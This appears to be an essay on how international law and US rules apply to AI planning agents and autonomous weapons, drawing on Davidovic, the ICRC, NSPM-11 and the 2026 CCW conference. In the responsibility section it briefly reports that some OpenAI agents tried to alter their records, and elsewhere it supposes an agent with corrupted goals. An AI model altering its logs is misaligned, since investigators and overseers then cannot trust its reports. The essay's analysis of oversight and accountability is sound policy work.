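The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, doubts that AI can do this in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use the context to judge which. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

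Ramos's own experience shows that people can get this wrong. In Afghanistan in 2009, the platoon's snipers and machine-gunners reported enemy movement, and intercepted radio messages supported their reports. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by spotting contradictions in the reports, but objects to letting it make the decision.

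For an agent that chooses its own method, proportionality may be even harder than distinction. The officer allowed five expected civilian deaths because closing the bridge seemed important enough to justify them. If the column turns back at midnight, closing the bridge may no longer justify any. The agent could then stay within the limit and still plan an unlawful attack, because the officer set the limit for a situation that no longer exists.

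### Reviewing a weapon that invents methods

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 is named after this rule.) Reviewers of LOCAAS, the unfielded weapon that hunted for launchers, could have examined its library of targets and the size of its search area. Reviewers of an agent have to approve it before anyone knows which methods it will devise.

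They could deal with this by reviewing a mission envelope instead of a list of methods. An approval might cover attacks on bridges with two named types of bomb, for instance, but not cyberattacks on a power station. The agent could still choose the evening attack within that envelope, so a review doesn't replace the precautions people must take for each attack.

It is also uncertain whether planning software needs a review at all, since it doesn't explode or fire anything. Under a CSIS proposal, the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right, as would the drone that delivers the explosive. That would bring some planning software under weapons rules. The words "means or method of warfare" may already be broad enough to cover it, but states can disagree.

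### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. This is correct, because Article 57 applies to an attack whether or not the attacker uses an AI agent. But two governments can both accept the article and disagree about whether an officer who approves only an objective and a limit has complied with it. The UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* argued in 2023 that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply.

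The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works to protect victims of war and promotes the law that governs it. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* bases its case on the concern that people who launch these weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the two bans that the UN and the ICRC want, one on weapons that deliberately target people and the other on unpredictable weapons, whose design or use prevents operators from foreseeing the outcome of using force.

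The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might not cover every machine that chooses its method. An officer who sends a drone to attack an isolated radar may know very well what it will destroy without knowing which route it will take. In the bridge example, the officer can't predict the hour of the attack, and the expected number of deaths depends on it. Under this proposal, a machine's freedom to choose its method therefore matters when the choice would change who the victims are.

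### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

Jovana Davidovic's paper on the kill chain makes a more general argument, about agents that never fire a weapon. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Force is justifiable only with human judgement and control suited to the context.
2. At the very least, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification for what happened.
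3. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely explain why a force struck one target and not another.
4. When a language-model agent does this work, it takes over the judgements that matter from people.
5. Human judgement therefore becomes ineffectual in that part of the kill chain, and armed forces can't justifiably use such agents there for the foreseeable future.

The premise that agents take over the important judgements rests on four of their features:

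- **Initiative:** the agent decides when it has enough information and when to ask a person. It might remember that shade from trees once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, and accept a less confident identification this time.
- **Interpretation:** the agent decides what ambiguous reports and instructions mean, in a way that people can't easily inspect.
- **Sub-goals:** by breaking an order into smaller tasks, the agent also reinterprets what the commander intended.
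- **Memory:** past events alter how the agent reads new ones, so it may treat two situations differently although they look the same to an observer. The observer can't tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

Davidovic adds that even an explicit rule about when to consult a person doesn't help much if a language model interprets it. Engineers can avoid this problem for some rules by putting them in separate software, and Davidovic recommends including parts that no language model interprets. Such software can make the agent ask a person before any strike within 500 metres of a hospital, but it can't make the agent ask before every strike that rests on a doubtful inference.

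The premise about explanation also needs some qualification, because commanders have always relied on other people to select their information. If an intelligence officer discards a hundred reports and passes on three, human judgement still explains the strike, although much of that judgement was the officer's. If an agent discards the reports, no person made that judgement. The argument is therefore strongest when an agent replaces a whole chain of staff officers, and weaker when people still examine the important reports.

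The argument also concerns a use that may be only beginning. Davidovic discusses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it.

### Three places to put the human judgement

Defenders of agents could argue that the people who design and test them supply the human judgement. Diplomats already accept that human control can include decisions made before a weapon is launched. Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide every step, but argues that their judgement can be too remote from the result to serve its purpose. If an agent sets its own sub-goals and changes them as its memory grows, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can sufficiently explain what it did.

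Her reply is convincing for agents with broad tasks and long memories, but less so for narrow ones. A mine may explode years after soldiers lay it, but their decision still explains the explosion because the mine can do only one thing. The important factor is how many choices the machine makes between the human decision and the result. An agent that starts each night with an empty memory and can only move four cameras is much closer to the mine in this respect than one that manages an air campaign for a month.

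Another objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, but finds it hard to imagine any oversight that isn't done by AI agents. The people in charge would then be judging whether the supervising agents work properly rather than, for example, whether a truck is carrying soldiers.

Suppose an agent resolves 2,000 conflicting reports an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each decision. Checking them all would take about 17 people. One person could check 120, or 6%. If 20 of the decisions are wrong, that person would see about one of them. Over a shift, these checks could reveal that the agent is getting worse, but most of its mistakes would go uncorrected. Supervision can therefore improve safety even when no person has judged each strike. In a slower operation, people could have time to check every decision, so supervision could provide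 both safety and human judgement.

The most practically important objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor files the charges, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the wrongful charge. Similarly, a commander who approves a target may be considering only the evidence an AI agent selected.

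This reply succeeds when the commander can't look behind the agent's summary, or has only 20 seconds to do so. It doesn't show that every final decision is a formality, because a prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and a commander may be able to watch live video of the target for ten minutes before deciding. The approval then depends on evidence the agent didn't select, although the agent still chose where the commander would look. If the agent never reported the truck with the hostage in it, the commander wouldn't know to ask for video of it.

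Davidovic thinks a ban on these uses is unrealistic because the agents are already coming into service. She recommends better tests, technical limits, and rules on how far human judgement may be from the result. She also wants policymakers to rely less on human judgement as a safeguard where it has become "window dressing". Her position is awkward, because if human judgement is necessary and agents make it impossible, the consistent response is to keep them out of these uses. Governments could also easily accept her advice to rely less on human judgement and ignore the more expensive advice about testing. But she is right that having a person sign off on every strike may make everyone less careful than they would be if they admitted that nobody was really checking.

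People also want human judgement for different reasons, which Davidovic lists as safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than a tired staff might improve safety but leave nobody responsible for the mistakes it does make.

### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine does something seriously wrong and nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. The commander didn't foresee it, the operator had no part in the choice, and the developers never intended it. Punishing the machine would be pointless. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) see a particular danger when AI agents manage a battle, because interactions between the parts of a complex system can produce behaviour that nobody programmed. Their example is an agent whose goals become corrupted,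 which could lead to unreliable intelligence or badly aimed weapons.

Criminal law widens the gap. Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, prosecutors generally have to show that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that they could secure the conviction of a commander whose weapon, while out of contact, killed someone in a way that could not have been foreseen. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three civilians, the operators reportedly chose only a type of target.

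Suppose a commander sends an agent on 50 missions, and tests indicate a 2% chance on each that it will choose an unlawful method. The chance of at least one unlawful attack is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The commander can expect that at least one attack in the campaign will probably be unlawful, but the risk on any particular mission is 2%. A trial would normally be about one attack, so the commander could plausibly deny having known that it would happen. Some courts have accepted recklessness instead of intent for attacks on civilians, which would make a conviction easier, but judges would still have to decide whether taking a 2% risk was reckless.

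The doctrine of *command responsibility* may not cover an agent's actions. Commanders are guilty under it if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an agent has no criminal intent in the legal sense, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Tan finds it similarly unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the tank formation would be responsible if the swarm broke the law after the tanks scattered.

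Holding commanders responsible for their own decision to use the machine is simpler and closer to what supporters of meaningful human command have in mind. A commander who sends an untested agent into a crowded city has made a bad decision, whatever the agent does next. The law could judge that decision by what the commander knew about the agent's tests, limits and earlier failures. This approach would leave a gap in responsibility only when a careful commander uses a well-tested agent and it still does something terrible. Human subordinates create the same problem, except that a court can try a soldier who commits a crime.

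Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is a serious obstacle to investigating a drone that destroys itself. A planning agent at headquarters can leave a full record of the reports it read and the plans it rejected, provided that it can't alter the record, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do. Planning agents may therefore be easier to investigate than such drones, even though they have a wider choice of method.

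A state can owe compensation for its forces' violations even if no individual had criminal intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would add enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Company liability would fill part of the gap left by criminal law, since developers often know most about how a system fails, though they might reply that they can't control where an army sends it.

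After the mistaken order to fire in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. An officer could say the same about an agent's plan, but it would mean less if the officer had seen only the finished plan and had only a few seconds to approve it.

### The American rules

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Tan points out that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

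That is reasonable up to a point, since a ship's gun that shoots at missiles over empty sea needs less human judgement than a drone over a market. But a commander can't easily tell in advance whether a particular arrangement complies. The directive does not require constant control of a weapon, so setting the target and area beforehand could be enough. The directive also doesn't apply to planning software.

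In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. There is no sign of a published revision as of early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one internally.

The memorandum covers all AI that national security agencies adopt, including planning software. It requires these systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". *Steerability* means that people can shape a system's behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and *controllability* means that they can monitor and correct it. An agent that chose the evening attack on the bridge could satisfy both requirements, because it pursued the officer's objective and the officer could have stopped it. The memorandum's general requirement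 to obey the law would still apply, but the memorandum gives no guidance on what a person must do when a machine chooses the method.

The memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable for their use of AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, notes that this places accountability in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. The arrangement makes sense if commanders have the time, training and information to refuse a system. But the memorandum's main purpose is to get AI adopted as quickly as possible, and the arrangement is weaker if commanders' superiors have already told them to do that.

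Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report in which officials acknowledged that AI projects don't always keep closely to the guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons that use AI to recognise targets.

Private companies have also tried to set limits. In February 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, partly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, went to court. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and CFR reports that people largely see this as a response to the dispute. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that the armed forces depend on. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not software suppliers,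 should decide how an army fights, but this leaves the government with more responsibility for setting good limits. The weapons part of the dispute also concerned permission to use force, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still let Claude plan a bombing campaign that people approve.

### The Geneva conference

International negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its group of government experts has spent years drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version, which Davidovic quotes, describes "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as necessary for compliance with international law and mentions distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

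The draft's reference to precautions covers the choice of method, because Article 57 regulates that choice. But the draft does not specify how much of the choice a person must make. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the draft covers human control both before and during a weapon's use, although once the enemy has jammed the communications link, people can control the weapon only through the instructions they gave before launch.

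The ICRC (2026) asked states to use the convention's November review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough.

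Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

The conference instead told the experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and the weapons used in Ukraine may change several times before then. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The experts now have a definite task after more than ten years of talks, but the UN and the ICRC had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

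### Do any of these rules cover the choice of method?

The table applies each rule to the agent that planned the attack on the bridge, assuming that an officer approved its plan.

| Rule | Does it apply to the planning agent? | What it requires about method |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | It applies to the people who plan or decide on the attack | Feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods |
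| Article 36 | Arguable | A legal review of new weapons, means and methods before use |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, because the agent isn't a weapon | Human judgement over the use of force |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Nothing specific |
| UN draft text | Probably not, because a person approves the strike | Enough human judgement and control to comply with the law, including the duty to take precautions |

Only Article 57 directly regulates how people choose a method for each attack, and its drafters assumed that people would do the planning. The newer rules, written with autonomous weapons in mind, deal mostly with the decision to use force.

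The experts who meet in 2027 could require a commander to approve how a machine compares methods, as well as its objective and limits. They could also require the machine to keep a record of the plans it rejected, so that investigators could check whether a safer one was available. In the bridge example, this would give the officer a chance to notice the 3 a.m. attack. But if the new instrument covers only weapons that strike without human intervention, neither requirement would apply to the software that planned the bombing.
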